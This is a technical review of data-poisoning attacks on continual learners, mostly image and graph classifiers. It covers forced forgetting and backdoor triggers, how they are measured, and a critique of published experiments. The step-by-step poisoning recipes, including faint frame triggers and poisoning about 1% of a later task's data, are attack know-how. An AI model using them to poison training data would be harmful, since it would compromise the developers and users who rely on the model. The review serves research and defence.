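# Attacks on continual learners: forced forgetting and trigger-based backdoors

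## Continual learning and attacks on training data

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks. The data arrive in stages, their distribution changes between stages, and the learner has free access only to the current data and at most a small store of old examples. Ordinary machine learning instead assumes that the whole training set is available at once. The main practical motive for continual learning is to avoid the cost of retraining. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how practitioners in industry periodically retrain entire networks from scratch, at great expense, because updating a network on new data alone makes it worse at what it could already do.

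A continual learner keeps training on new data, so an attacker who can tamper with that data can change what the model does. The attacker may want to cause forced forgetting, a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs from an earlier task than the same learner would have without the attack. Or the attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

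### Why sequential training overwrites earlier knowledge

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters. Training on task A adjusts those parameters, in many small steps, to values that give low error on A. When training on task B begins, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) measures only errors on B. Each step therefore moves the parameters in the direction that reduces B's errors fastest, regardless of the effect on A, and they drift away from the values that worked for A. The resulting loss of accuracy on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens even without an attacker.

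McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data caused a network to forget old tasks drastically. This contradicted the 1986 expectation of Hinton and colleagues that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity, since, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved. Most remedies therefore bring some information about the old tasks into the training on the new one, though the model often learns the new task somewhat less well as a result.

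### Three settings and the usual benchmarks

Most experiments in this field use MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, showed that the same sequence of tasks poses three quite different problems, depending on what the model must predict at test time.

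In the task-incremental setting, the model is given the task identity. For an image from the first pair, it only has to choose between 0 and 1, and it can use a separate output layer for each pair. In the domain-incremental setting, the model isn't given the task identity, but it doesn't need it because all tasks share the same two labels, "first of its pair" and "second of its pair". Here, that means classifying digits as even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, the model must choose among all the classes seen so far, which here means identifying the digit from 0 to 9, even though it never trained on 1s and 2s in the same task.

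Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels by a different fixed permutation for each task. Rotated MNIST rotates the images by a different fixed angle for each task. Both are most naturally domain-incremental, since the ten labels stay the same while the images change. They also have class-incremental versions, in which a 3 under one rotation and a 3 under another count as separate classes. Other benchmarks split harder datasets by class. Split CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and Split SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) each have five two-class tasks, and Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes.

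### Protecting old parameters: elastic weight consolidation

A regularisation-based method penalises changes to parameters or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well on a task, so a good solution for B probably exists close to the solution already found for A. EWC searches for it there. Its loss while learning B is

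$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of training on A, and $F_i$ measures how important that parameter was to A. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\lambda/2$, which only rescales $\lambda$.) They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important parameter.

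The importance $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, a benchmark study of EWC and other methods on graph data, gives the formula in a convenient form, as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the label:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_A}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

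$F_i$ is large if a slight change in parameter $i$ would substantially alter the model's probabilities on task A. Computing it takes one more pass over A's data after training on A ends, and the learner then needs only the old parameter values and their importances. The justification is Bayesian. The posterior over the parameters given task A's data serves as the prior for task B, and EWC approximates that prior by a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, with precision $F_i$ for parameter $i$.

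Weighting the penalty by importance matters. On Permuted MNIST, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that an equal penalty on every parameter preserved much of task A but left too little freedom to learn B properly, whereas EWC managed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Permuted and Rotated MNIST and also found that EWC caused much less forgetting than plain training, though it learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. The penalty only compares parameters with parameters and doesn't check the new data, so an attacker's poisoned examples enter $\mathcal{L}_B$ on the same terms as clean ones.

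### Rehearsing old tasks: deep generative replay

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training data for a new task. Deep generative replay (DGR), introduced in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), uses generated examples. It pairs a classifier, the "solver", with a generator, a second network that learns to produce images resembling the training data. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images like those from earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. A new solver then trains on a mixture of these and the real new data, and a new generator trains on the same mixture of images, for use when the next task arrives.

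The original paper leaves the mixing ratio free. Van de Ven and Tolias fixed it by the number of tasks so far, $T$, counting the current one, and the research on attacks uses their version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} .$$

At the second task, new and old data have equal weight. At the fifth, the new data have a weight of one fifth and the replayed data four fifths. If the generator covers the $T-1$ earlier tasks evenly, each has a weight of $1/T$, the same as the new task. A variant called DGR with distillation labels the replayed images with the old solver's probabilities for all classes instead of its single most likely class.

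The new solver learns the old solver's mistakes from its labels, and replay is also limited by the quality of the generator. These limits hardly mattered on plain MNIST, where Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five solvers, each after the first learning only from its predecessor's generated data, and accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%. But Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, measured only 22% accuracy for DGR on a ten-task Permuted MNIST with a small convolutional network, before any attack, and attributed this to the quality of the generator. Shin and colleagues had reported nearly full accuracy on permuted digits, so the results evidently depend heavily on the implementation.

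### Other learners, and how they compare

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty as EWC but estimates each parameter's importance during training, from the path the parameters take. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to reproduce the old model's output probabilities on the new task's inputs. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) stores some old examples and restricts each update so that the loss on them cannot rise. Context-dependent gating (XdG) switches off a different random subset of units for each task, so it works only when the model is told which task it is doing.

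In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) tested most of these methods on Split MNIST under all three settings. The figures are final test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five tasks. A-GEM could store 100 examples per class.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
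| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| A-GEM | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
| DGR | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

EWC, SI and LwF score roughly 20% in the class-incremental column, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. These methods can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while learning to separate 2 from 3, but their training never compares a 1 with a 2. DGR does well on the digits but barely beats plain sequential training on Split CIFAR-100, scoring 9.7% against 7.7% in the class-incremental setting.

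These baselines limit what an attack experiment can show. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) leaves EWC and SI out of its Split MNIST tests because attacking methods that already fail there would be pointless. Its evidence on those two methods comes from Rotated MNIST, where the tasks closely resemble one another.

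### Poisoning and the one-shot backdoor

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and manipulates inputs at test time. A backdoor attack uses both. In its standard form the attacker

1. takes a small share of the training images and adds the trigger to each;
2. gives them a false label, the target class;
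3. puts them back among the clean examples and lets the victim train as usual;
4. adds the trigger, after deployment, to any input that should come out as the target class.

The model learns both the ordinary relation between images and labels and the planted one between the trigger and the target class. Its accuracy on unmarked inputs stays high, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made the method widely known in 2017 with *BadNets*, a paper about the supply chain through which developers obtain models. Their trigger was static, with the same pattern in the same place on every image. Later attackers have used triggers that vary from input to input, physical objects in the scene, and particular words in a text. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot than those in the "dirty-label" attacks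 described here.

In this attack, the victim trains once, on data from the same distribution as the test data. Neither condition holds for a continual learner. An attacker who poisons the fifth task to damage the first needs the trigger to work on images unlike those it was planted in. If the attacker poisons the first task instead, the trigger must still work after four more rounds of training.

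### What an attacker may hold

Published attacks differ widely in the capabilities they require, and a high success rate means little unless the reader knows what those are. An attacker may have any combination of the following.

- The training data of one task. In Umer and Polikar (2022), *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the last task only, amounting to 1% of its data, and has no access to the model's parameters.
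- The training data of several tasks. The attacker in Umer and Polikar's 2021 paper poisons every task except the target task, the earlier one that the attack is meant to damage.
- Data from an earlier task. To attack DGR, Umer and Polikar's attacker adds the trigger to images of the target task and slips them into a later task's data. This is a larger assumption than it may appear, since the learner itself may no longer have those images.
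- The trained model. An attacker with the parameters can work out how particular examples would move them, or can alter them directly. One of the two attackers in Guo and colleagues controls the training of a single task, and the weights then pass to developers who train them further in good faith.
- The training code. Their other attacker changes how a shared codebase computes the loss. The altered code adds triggers to the victim's own examples as they pass through, so this attacker needs neither the data nor the training settings.
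- Access to test inputs. A backdoor does nothing until a triggered input arrives, so someone must be able to put the trigger there, on a road sign for example. Forced forgetting needs no such access.

### Repeated chances for the attacker, missing data for the defender

A continual learner trains on new data with every task, which gives an attacker more chances to tamper than the single training set of a conventional model. An attacker who misses one task can try the next, or can spread a small amount of poison over several. Umer and Polikar argue that being able to choose the timing makes the attack harder to detect, because the poisoned examples may appear long after the target task and in a task that seems unrelated to it. However, the updates that overwrite old tasks may also overwrite a planted trigger.

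Poisoned data is hard to find and remove in continual learning because the learner has usually discarded its earlier training data. A defender who suspects a conventional model can search its training set for mislabelled examples, remove them and retrain. By a continual learner's fifth task, nobody can inspect the data from the third or retrain on the first to repair the damage. Ordinary forgetting can also hide an attack. In Umer and Polikar's Rotated MNIST runs with no attacker present, EWC finished with 88% accuracy on the first task and about 96% or 97% on the others. A defender who saw only those final figures could not have told whether the gap was natural. Keeping a small set of clean test images from each task would let the defender follow the decline as it happened, but it would not expose a backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger.

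## Forced forgetting and backdoors defined and told apart

Two questions are enough to tell forced forgetting from a backdoor, and to classify most other attacks on continual learners:

1. Does the damage appear on clean inputs, or only on inputs with the trigger?
2. Does the attacker choose the label that the affected inputs receive?

Forced forgetting makes the model misclassify clean inputs, and the attacker doesn't care which wrong labels they receive. A standard backdoor affects only triggered inputs and makes the model assign them to the target class. Two other combinations are less familiar. An attacker may use a trigger to cause any wrong label, or may want a few clean inputs, such as one person's photograph, to receive a particular false label.

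| | Attacker leaves the label open | Attacker chooses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on clean inputs | Forced forgetting | Misclassification of selected clean inputs |
| Damage only on triggered inputs | Untargeted backdoor | Standard backdoor |

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on clean inputs and a standard backdoor on the same learner. Their system classifies network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. It learns new kinds in four stages, replaying stored examples of the old ones, and the attacker tampers with that store. When the attacker falsely labeled up to 1% of the stored examples, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The backdoor's trigger was the timing between packets, which an attacker can control when sending them. Overall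 accuracy stayed above 0.97, while 95% to 100% of the triggered traffic received the attacker's label. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would notice the first attack at once but could easily miss the backdoor.

Overall accuracy combines old classes with the newest ones, though, so it can't establish that the false labels caused forgetting. The collapsed score almost equals the 0.0052 that the same model reached with plain sequential training and no replay. That would fit an attack that cancelled replay's protection, but only separate accuracies for each stage could confirm it.

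### Three meanings of "targeted"

Researchers call an attack "targeted" when the attacker has chosen a task, a class or particular examples, and they often don't specify which. In Huayu Li and Ditzler's 2022 paper on "targeted data poisoning", the target is a task. According to *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Li and Ditzler's attacker knows the model's parameters and slightly changes the current training data so that training on it makes the model forget one particular earlier task. The attacker doesn't choose a label.

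Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, call an attack targeted when the attacker chooses a class to which the model should assign every triggered image. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, follow a general survey of poisoning and call an attack targeted when it changes the predictions for chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone, and indiscriminate when it lowers performance overall. Under their definition, a backdoor is a special case of a targeted attack, in which the trigger determines the affected inputs.

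An attack can therefore target a task without targeting a class, or the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues call most earlier attacks on continual learners "non-targeted" because those attacks lower accuracy without dictating a label. Yet they also describe several of them, including Umer and Polikar's, as aiming to damage the first task. Nguyen and colleagues' own backdoor has a target class but no target task, since it should work on images from any class, whether the model learned that class before or after the poisoning.

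Pawlak and colleagues study an attacker who corrupts the images of a single task, for example by blurring them, without knowing which tasks come before or after. The model then does worse on both the earlier and later tasks.

### Measuring forgetting against a control run

Let $a_{t,j}$ be the accuracy on clean test inputs from task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $t$. If the sequence has $T$ tasks, forgetting on task $j$ is the best past accuracy minus the final accuracy:

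$$F_j = \max_{j \le t < T} a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}.$$

A simpler version starts from $a_{j,j}$, the accuracy just after the model learned the task. The two versions differ only when later training improves the model's accuracy on an old task before making it worse.

Either way, $F_j$ includes forgetting that would have happened without an attacker. To isolate the attacker's contribution, the experimenter needs a control run, in which the same learner trains on the same tasks in the same order with the same settings, but on clean data. Forced forgetting is the excess over that run:

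$$F_j^{\text{forced}} = F_j^{\text{attacked}} - F_j^{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 95% on task 1 just after learning it. By the end of the task sequence, its score on that task falls to 88% without an attack and 60% with one. Of the 35 points the attacked model loses, 7 are natural forgetting and 28 are forced. Attributing all 35 to the attack would overstate the attack's effect by a quarter.

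Suppose another attacker plants a backdoor in the same learner. The learner finishes with 88% clean accuracy on task 1, the same as the control, so its forced forgetting is zero. But it assigns 90% of triggered images to the target class.

Accuracy also varies from run to run because training starts from random parameter values, and the difference between two runs includes the variation of both. A forced loss of 2 points means little if control runs differ by 3. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average their results over five runs in *BadGCL*, a study of backdoors in continual learning on graphs. Nguyen and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues average theirs over three. Victims usually can't subtract a control run because they have no clean copy of the data to train one on.

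The forgetting score also misses harm to tasks the model hasn't learned yet. If, again with invented numbers, poisoning limits a later task to a peak accuracy of 70% and the task is still at 70% at the end, its forgetting score is zero, even though the control reaches 90%. Pawlak and colleagues treat this as a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and measure it alongside forgetting. The difference in final accuracy between the poisoned model and the control includes both kinds of loss but can't separate them.

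### Backdoors that cause forgetting by accident

Li and colleagues also report results without poisoning, so the subtraction is possible for attacks meant as backdoors. Their learners classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and its connections to other nodes. One dataset, CoraFull, has 70 classes split into 35 tasks of two, and the attacker can interfere only with the first task. The figures below are percentages for a replay-based learner at the end of the sequence, with forgetting averaged over tasks.

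| Attack on the first task | Forgetting, task-incremental | Attack success, task-incremental | Forgetting, class-incremental | Attack success, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | – | 5.04 | – |
| Fixed subgraph trigger | 19.21 | 55.38 | 68.42 | 3.12 |
| Latent task backdoor | 6.88 | 83.15 | 52.11 | 2.98 |
| BadGCL | 0.92 | 99.46 | 4.92 | 98.74 |

In the class-incremental setting, the latent task backdoor, one of the two attacks by Guo and colleagues, added 47 points of forgetting and left the trigger almost useless. The attacker meant to plant a backdoor but caused forced forgetting. BadGCL caused no more forgetting than normal training in that setting, and its trigger still worked.

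Li and colleagues had to adapt the latent attack from images to graphs, so these numbers don't show how well the original works. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with static triggers and the larger of their two networks, the original attack lowered clean accuracy by only about 4% to 5%. Still, a paper that calls its attack a backdoor should report how much forgetting the attack causes compared with a control.

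### Measuring attack success

A backdoor needs at least two figures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Li and colleagues build both into their definition of a persistent backdoor. After every later task, clean accuracy must stay within a set tolerance of the unattacked learner's, and attack success must stay within another tolerance of its value when the attacker left. If $y^\star$ is the target class and $x^+$ is input $x$ with the trigger added, the attack success rate is

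$$\text{ASR} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^+) = y^\star \mid y \neq y^\star\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. The condition $y \neq y^\star$ excludes inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 50% on a balanced two-class task.

A trigger's success on a poisoned model is no evidence of a backdoor if the trigger works equally well on a clean model, so attack tests need a clean model as a control. Nguyen and colleagues designed a trigger by optimising it on a substitute model, then added it to the inputs of clean learners. In four combinations of learner and dataset, the clean learners assigned between 34% and 97% of the triggered images to the target class. The trigger had become an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that fools an ordinary model. When the researchers changed the loss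 function used to design the trigger, the rate on clean learners fell to zero in all four cases. Guo and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from adversarial perturbations, because a backdoor requires a change to the model as well as to the input.

### A trigger with no chosen label

A trigger that makes a ten-class model choose evenly among the nine wrong answers, while leaving clean inputs unaffected, is a backdoor. The model's accuracy on triggered inputs is zero, but the standard measure, the attack success rate for a particular class, is only 11%, so the attack looks like a failure. The right measure is how much the trigger lowers the model's accuracy, compared with how much it lowers a clean model's.

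Zhong and colleagues use this measure for an attack they describe as an untargeted backdoor, which should make the model fail on triggered inputs from any task while clean accuracy stays close to normal. They tested it on eleven learners and also added the trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner, to the inputs of models trained without poison.

Zhong and colleagues score their attack as untargeted, but they train it with a target label, giving all the poisoned examples in a task the label of that task's first class. On domain-incremental Permuted MNIST, where every task shares the labels 0 to 9, the model therefore learns to associate the checkerboard with 0. When the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the first task's data, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images fell to 14.48%. A model that labeled every triggered image 0 would still score about 10%, because about one image in ten is a 0.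 The result is thus close to what a standard backdoor would produce, although accuracy alone doesn't show which wrong labels the model predicted.

### Learners that favour recent classes

In the class-incremental setting, a learner that forgets badly often mistakes old classes for recent ones. Suppose, as an extreme hypothetical case, that after the last task of Split MNIST a model labels every image as 8 or 9. It recognises real 8s and 9s and splits the older digits evenly between the two labels. An attacker who had not tampered with training could choose 9 as the target class, add a meaningless pattern to the test images and report a 44% success rate, because half the images of the eight older digits and none of the 8s would be labelled 9. If the target class were 0, the rate would be zero because the model never predicts 0.

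A fair test compares the same images with and without the trigger, on both the attacked model and the control. The backdoor accounts only for the extra share of images classified as the target class when the trigger is present and the model has been attacked.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the target class on a 200-class image dataset split into ten tasks. Against one learner, attack success was 99.56% when the target class came from task 1, 99.61% from task 4 and 99.89% from task 10. They attribute the slight rise to the model having less time to forget the backdoor. A bias towards recent classes would also raise attack success for later target classes, and with all three figures so close to 100%, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Attack success was 0.00% for learners trained without poisoned images, but the target class there was apparently from task 1, which a bias towards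 recent classes would make the learners less likely to predict.

The bias can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the target class must come from the first task because the attacker doesn't know the later labels. Under the fixed subgraph attack, the class-incremental learner's average clean accuracy was only 13.83%. A model that has almost stopped predicting the first task's classes can't assign triggered inputs to them, so the attack's 3.12% success rate may reflect general forgetting rather than loss of the trigger in particular.

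### "Any task to one class" in the three settings

Nguyen and colleagues state the usual ambition of a backdoor in continual learning: the model should assign a triggered input from any class to one target class, whenever someone tests it. Whether this is possible depends on which answers the model may give. Li and colleagues write the model's choice as

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \Omega_t} f_y(x),$$

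where $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for label $y$ and $\Omega_t$ is the set of allowed answers. In the class-incremental setting, $\Omega_t$ contains every class seen so far. The attacker's goal then means what it appears to mean, once the model has learned the target class. In the domain-incremental setting, all tasks share the same labels, so the target label is always available, though its meaning may change. On Split MNIST, a target label of "first of its pair" means that the model should call a triggered 3 even.

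In the task-incremental setting, $\Omega_t$ contains only the current task's classes. Suppose the target class is the digit 0, from the first task of Split MNIST. When the model sees a triggered 7, it may answer only 6 or 7. Attack success on that task is zero however well the trigger works, because the target class isn't among the allowed answers. An experimenter can get round this by

- testing only inputs from the target class's own task;
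- defining the target by position, as the first class of whichever task the input belongs to;
- counting any wrong answer as a success.

When each task has two classes, an input from the second class has only one possible wrong label. The last two options therefore give the same result for that input, and it makes no practical difference whether the attacker chose the label.

Reported figures depend on this choice. Under Li and colleagues' own rule, BadGCL's 99.46% in the task-incremental setting can refer only to nodes from the first task or to a target defined by position. They tested eight older graph backdoors on the same dataset and learner. Success rates were 50% to 55% in the task-incremental setting, about what guessing between two answers would give, and about 3% in the class-incremental setting, where the model had 70 possible answers. The triggers evidently still disturbed the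 models, which classified 72% to 86% of clean nodes correctly in the task-incremental setting, but there is little sign that they steered the models to a particular class.

Guo and colleagues describe their experiments as task-based. They illustrate the attacker's aim on Split CIFAR-10 with a dog image that the model labels as a cat because it contains the trigger. In the dataset's usual class order, dogs share a task with deer, and cats share one with birds. A model that could only choose between the current task's classes couldn't make that mistake, so either the model could also choose classes from other tasks or the researchers grouped the classes differently.

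Damage can spread between tasks even when they have separate outputs, because the layers beneath those outputs are usually shared. Zhong and colleagues tested five learners in the task-incremental setting. In all but XdG, which gives each task a largely separate part of the network, a trigger planted in one task also lowered accuracy on others.

### How Guo and colleagues divide earlier work

Guo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on continual learners aimed either to degrade performance on target tasks or to induce artificial catastrophic forgetting, and that targeted backdoors needed more study. They later call the first kind of attack "model poisoning" and add a third kind, "generating false memories". They also distinguish backdoors from data poisoning, which they say mainly aims to lower overall performance. Pawlak and colleagues instead count backdoors as a form of data poisoning,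 which fits better because many attackers plant backdoors by altering training data.

The division identifies a difference in aims, since few earlier attackers had tried to send triggered inputs from many tasks to one chosen class. But it doesn't consistently separate damage on clean inputs from damage on triggered ones. The table compares Guo and colleagues' grouping of five attacks with where the damage appears, according to Zhong and colleagues and Pawlak and colleagues.

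| Attack | Guo and colleagues' group | Damage appears on | Tasks the attacker aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huayu Li and Ditzler, 2022 | Artificial forgetting | Clean inputs | One earlier task |
| Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020 | Artificial forgetting | Triggered inputs | The first task |
| Umer and Polikar, 2021 | False memories | Triggered inputs | The first task |
| Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023 | Artificial forgetting | Clean inputs, after training with a planted pattern | Earlier tasks |
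| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Degrading target tasks | Triggered inputs | Any task |

Zhong and colleagues' attack is in the wrong group on both counts, since it leaves clean accuracy almost intact and isn't directed at a particular task. Umer and colleagues' two attacks are in different groups, although both use triggers to damage the first task. Pawlak and colleagues list the 2020 attack as a backdoor. A model that fails on triggered images from the first task but still classifies the clean ones correctly hasn't forgotten the task. Kang, Shi and Zhang's attack on generative replay is harder to place, because it plants a pattern that ends up causing forgetting.

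## Triggers that make a model fail on one earlier task

Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar of Rowan University developed a backdoor attack aimed at one earlier task over the course of three papers. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, planted a visible trigger in models trained with EWC. The next year Umer and Polikar replaced it with a frame too faint for the eye and attacked SI and deep generative replay as well. In 2022 Umer and Polikar cut the poisoning down to one task and added tests on colour photographs. The procedure hardly changed:

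1. The model learns task 1, the target task, from clean data.
2. During a later task, the attacker adds a small set of images, about 1% of the training data, that carry the trigger and a false label.
3. The model trains on the mixture as usual.
4. After the last task, the attacker adds the trigger to test images from task 1.

The attacker does not poison task 1's training data. Doing so would be an ordinary backdoor attack, because the model would learn the trigger on the same kind of image that the attacker later adds it to. Umer and Polikar also thought that poisoning this data would be easier to detect.

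### How a trigger crosses from one task to another

When attacking EWC and SI, the attacker makes the poisoned images from copies of current-task images. The clean originals stay in the training set, so the network may see the same 7 labelled 7 without the trigger and 0 with it. Because the two images differ only in the trigger, the simplest way to fit both labels is to learn that the trigger means 0 whatever else the image contains. This rule doesn't depend on the task.

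The later trigger is a faint rectangular frame around the digit, made by raising pixel values from 0 to 0.03, where 1 is white. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are tilted at a different angle in each task, but the frame stays in the same place, on pixels that are black in most clean images. The frame therefore gives the network almost the same signal on an upright 7 from task 1 as on a tilted 7 from task 5.

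The frame is faint but large. In the 2022 version it is five pixels wide, so it covers 460 of the image's 784 pixels. Each hidden unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a unit's weights on those 460 pixels averaged 0.1 (an invented figure), the frame would add about 1.4 to that sum, enough to change the unit's output noticeably.

EWC's importance formula suggests why its penalty offers little protection here. For the weight $w_{jk}$ from pixel $k$ to hidden unit $j$, the gradient is

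$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial w_{jk}} = \delta_j\, x_k ,$$

where $x_k$ is the pixel's value and $\delta_j$ measures how strongly the log-probability depends on the unit's total input. If the pixel is black in every image of task 1, then $x_k = 0$ throughout, the importance of the weight is zero, and EWC lets later tasks change it freely. The frame lies mostly on such pixels. This is a deduction for fully connected networks, and none of the three papers measures the importances of those weights.

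The trigger must also be linked to an output that the model uses for the targeted task. In the domain-incremental setting, all tasks share the same output units, so a connection from the frame to the unit for 0 works on images from any task. Umer and Polikar say their attack can use unrelated tasks because the set of labels is fixed. In the task-incremental setting, as van de Ven and Tolias implement it, each task has its own output units. Poisoning task 5 then links the trigger to an output that the model does not use when it classifies an image from task 1. The attack can harm task 1 only through the shared hidden layers, which gives the attacker much less control over which wrong label the model outputs.

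The attacker selects the target task at test time by deciding which images to mark, since nothing in the poisoning of EWC or SI singles out task 1. In the domain-incremental setting, the same trigger should work at least as well on tasks 2 to 5, because some or all of the poisoned images came from them. Umer and Polikar tested those tasks only with clean images, so their results can't show that the damage is specific to task 1.

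### Partial damage to EWC

Umer, Dawson and Polikar ran their 2020 experiments on Permuted MNIST and Split MNIST, in what Umer and Polikar later described as the task-incremental setting. They compared a sustained attack, which poisoned successive later tasks, with an acute attack on the last task alone and a short-term attack of intermediate length. They measured accuracy on task 1 with the trigger on 10%, 25% or 50% of the test images.

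A score on such a mixture understates the damage because the clean images hold it up. If a share $p$ of the images carries the trigger, then

$$a_{\text{mixed}} = (1-p)\,a_{\text{clean}} + p\,a_{\text{trig}},
\qquad
a_{\text{trig}} = \frac{a_{\text{mixed}} - (1-p)\,a_{\text{clean}}}{p}.$$

On Permuted MNIST under the sustained attack, the model scored 0.9797 on clean images from task 1 and 0.6864 when half of them carried the trigger. Its accuracy on the triggered half was therefore

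$$a_{\text{trig}} = \frac{0.6864 - 0.5 \times 0.9797}{0.5} \approx 0.39 .$$

The same calculation for the acute attack gives a much smaller effect.

| Attack on Permuted MNIST | Clean images | Half with trigger | Triggered images alone (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 0.9797 | 0.6864 | 0.39 |
| Acute | 0.9805 | 0.9136 | 0.85 |

The calculation assumes that the unmarked half was about as easy as the full test set. It also doubles any error in the mixed score, and would multiply it by ten if only 10% of the images carried the trigger. The gap between 0.39 and 0.85 is too large for that to matter much.

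If the triggered images came evenly from all ten digits, a model that labeled them all 0 would score about 0.10. The sustained attack was therefore effective but incomplete. After the acute attack, the model still classified about 85% of the triggered images correctly. Separate output units for each task would help explain this. The permutations may also have weakened the effect, since they scatter the digit's pixels differently in each task and leave little of the image reliably blank.

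Accuracy on Split MNIST has to be judged differently because each task has only two classes. MNIST's test set contains 980 images of 0 and 1,135 of 1, so a trigger that made the model label every image 0, or every image 1, would still leave 46% or 54% correct. If clean accuracy were 99% and half the images carried the trigger, overall accuracy would be between 73% and 77%. That would be a smaller drop than the fall to 69% on Permuted MNIST, even though the trigger worked every time.

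### Near-total failure on Rotated MNIST

In 2021 and 2022, Umer and Polikar moved to the domain-incremental setting. They made 0 the target class and put the faint frame on every test image from task 1 except the 0s. The attacker poisoned all four later tasks in the 2021 work but only the fifth task in the 2022 work. The table shows percentage accuracy on task 1 after all five tasks. Online EWC is a variant of EWC that keeps one running penalty instead of a separate one for each past task.

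| Learner | No attack | Tasks 2–5 poisoned | Only task 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Online EWC | 87.1 | 9.7 | 11 |
| SI | 88.3 | 11.1 | 14 |
| DGR | 95.5 | 11.6 | 11 |
| DGR with distillation | 96.8 | 10.5 | 11 |

The scores fall to about 10% rather than zero because the 0s, which make up 9.8% of the MNIST test set, carry no trigger and the model still recognises them. A model that classified almost every 0 correctly and every triggered image wrongly would score 9.7%, as EWC does, so EWC's accuracy on triggered images is close to zero.

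Umer and Polikar state that the attack forced all the triggered images into class 0 whichever learner they used. The 2022 result for SI doesn't quite support that. Even if the model recognised every 0, these would account for only 9.8 percentage points of its 14% accuracy, so it must also have classified around 4% or 5% of the triggered images of other digits correctly. Accuracy also doesn't show which wrong label an image received. The attacker's chosen label is likely, given how the attacker trained the model, but the papers report no attack success rate on Rotated MNIST to confirm it.

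Poisoning one task did almost as much damage as poisoning four, but on Permuted MNIST the sustained attack had been far stronger than the acute one. The shared output layer could plausibly explain the difference, but the trigger and the dataset also changed. Running the 2022 attack on Rotated MNIST with separate outputs for each task would isolate the effect of the output layer.

### Replay and images from the target task

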